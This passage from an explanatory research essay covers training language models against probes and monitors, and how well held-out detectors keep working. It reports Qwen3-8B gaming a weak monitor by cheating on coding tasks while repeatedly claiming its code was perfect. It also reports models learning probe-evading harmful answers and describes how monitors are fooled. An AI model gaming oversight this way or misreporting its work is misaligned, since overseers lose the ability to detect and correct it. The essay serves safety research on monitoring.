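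*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* directly compares freezing the probes during training, continuously updating them, and refitting them from scratch. After Mistral had trained against 16 nonlinear probes, new linear probes detected harmfulness with AUROCs of 0.85, 0.85 and 0.84 respectively, compared with 0.88 for the original model. On Llama, the figures were 0.87, 0.87 and 0.86, compared with 0.89. The test used 250 harmful and 250 harmless answers, which gives each AUROC a standard error of about 0.015, so the experiment found no measurable extra loss in detection from refitting.

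This is good evidence against the idea that refitting quickly destroys a probe's target, but the training was brief, with at most about 200,000 tokens of answers in each run. The AUROCs also come from whichever layer was easiest to read, and some later layers became harder to read when the researchers refitted from scratch. They tested only whether linear probes still worked, so Nanda's question about activation oracles is still open.

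Errors may also be easier to hide than harmfulness. A model has to represent the topic of a text to process it, and a probe can often detect harmfulness from the topic alone. A false date looks much like a true one, so a model could probably stop representing the difference without much harm to its other abilities.

Nanda considered freezing the probe safer for auditing, but it left most of the harmful behaviour in place. The trade-off may be smaller in reinforcement learning. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, Taufeeque and colleagues found that periodically retraining the probes made little difference to how honest the models became.

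### Training a signal to be clearer

Read literally, Mowshowitz's rule also forbids joint detection training, because the detector's score is part of the loss. But his reason for the rule applies much less here, because a missed error raises the loss, so training does not reward hiding it.

A reader of Byrnes's post makes a similar exception for training that favours readability, such as a method that improves a model by rewriting its prompt instead of changing its weights. The prompt has to be clear enough for the model to follow, so people can read it to see what the model has learned. They act on what they read only after training ends, so the training doesn't reward hiding anything.

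The argument for a held-out detector still applies in a weaker form. A jointly trained detector can learn the labeller's mistakes or patterns found only in the training data, so an auditor would need independent labels and unfamiliar tasks to test it. Developers should also check whether joint training makes other detectors, such as probes for deception, less accurate.

Later training can change the incentive. If developers create a clear error signal and then reward the model for keeping it low, the reward amounts to a probe penalty. Rewarding confident answers could have a similar effect if the signal makes the model hesitate. The exception therefore covers only the stage that trains the signal, and developers would need to protect the signal in every stage after that.

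### Proposed safeguards

**Keep the signal out of the reward.** If a low score never earns a reward, training has no direct reason to suppress the signal. Developers who do use the score can at least avoid sending gradients through the probe. In standard reinforcement learning, the update for one answer is proportional to

(reward − average reward) · ∇ log P(answer)

Here P is the probability the model assigns to its answer, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. A probe penalty changes the reward, which is just a number in this formula. The update makes the whole answer more or less likely, but does not directly teach the model to write the same answer with different hidden states.

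The model can still learn to write answers that the probe misses, and its hidden states may change as a side effect. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* describes a study by Gupta and Jenner, who rewarded models for harmful answers that evaded a probe. When they ran identical text through the original and trained models, about 30% of the evasion remained, so that part came from changed hidden states. Scoring the text with a frozen copy of the model would prevent that part, but not the evasion that comes from different wording.

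Byrnes proposes a deeper separation, modelled on the human brain. He agrees with Mowshowitz about straightforward training of language models, but argues that in the brain, beliefs and desires are separate and are learned in different ways. The belief that a friend is suffering can trigger an innate negative reward, but that reward doesn't directly rewrite the belief. An AI built this way could still stumble on a deceptive plan that sets off no alarm and learn to repeat it. Language models lack this separation, and nobody knows whether developers could build it in without making the models less capable.

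**Keeping a second detector out of training** can reveal whether a model has merely learned to satisfy the detector it was trained against. Daniel Kokotajlo, quoted in *Held-out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, a post from the research group Aether, adds that developers shouldn't train on "anything remotely similar to it either". The post tests whether this is enough. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on coding tasks that were easy to cheat on, used one detector to penalise cheating, and watched several others. Some detectors were language models that read the text, and others were probes on a frozen copy of the original model.

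In one run, a weak language model read Qwen's reasoning and code and supplied the penalty. Qwen learned to write hundreds of times that its code was perfect, whether or not it had cheated. The AUROC of a stronger language model that read the same text but played no part in training fell from 0.996 to 0.810. The probes could no longer distinguish cheating from honest work at all. A frozen copy and a held-out detector can therefore both fail when the model changes how it writes.

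This was an extreme case, and the study covers one model and one environment. Training against strong monitors tended to make most of the other detectors more accurate. Detectors also often scored cheating lower than before but still above honest work, so a new threshold would have made them useful again. The researchers recommend relying on a held-out detector only when there is evidence that it will keep working under the kind of training being used. Checking it several times during training would catch a gradual decline, but developers who keep adjusting the training until the detector's results look good are, in effect, training on it.

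McGrath suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. Tools used in training run constantly, so they have to use little compute, whereas an audit before release can use slower and more thorough ones, such as activation oracles. Detectors that work differently are less likely to miss the same things. But many interpretability tools share assumptions about how models represent information, and McGrath accepts that this limits how independent they can be. Aether's results show that even probes and language models that read the text can fail together.

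A signal for factual errors is easier to audit, because people can check a sample of answers against reliable sources. If the signal stays low on wrong answers, the auditor knows that the signal has failed, whatever happened inside the model. Auditing is harder for deception, which depends on what the model believed, and for questions that nobody can yet answer.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* proposes running safety evaluations on the version of the model from before any training on internals, and publishing that version too. It compares such training to natural selection. If developers keep removing the bad behaviour they detect while other training creates more, the bad behaviour that remains will be the kind they can't detect. Testing the earlier version could show what the model was like before this selection began, but not which errors the newer version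 makes, so an error signal would need to be tested on both.

The researchers who trained the observer role advise against training the assistant on the observer's reports. Because the two roles share weights, penalising the assistant whenever the observer reported an error would also change the observer. The observer could then report fewer errors because it had become worse at detecting them, even if the assistant made as many as before.
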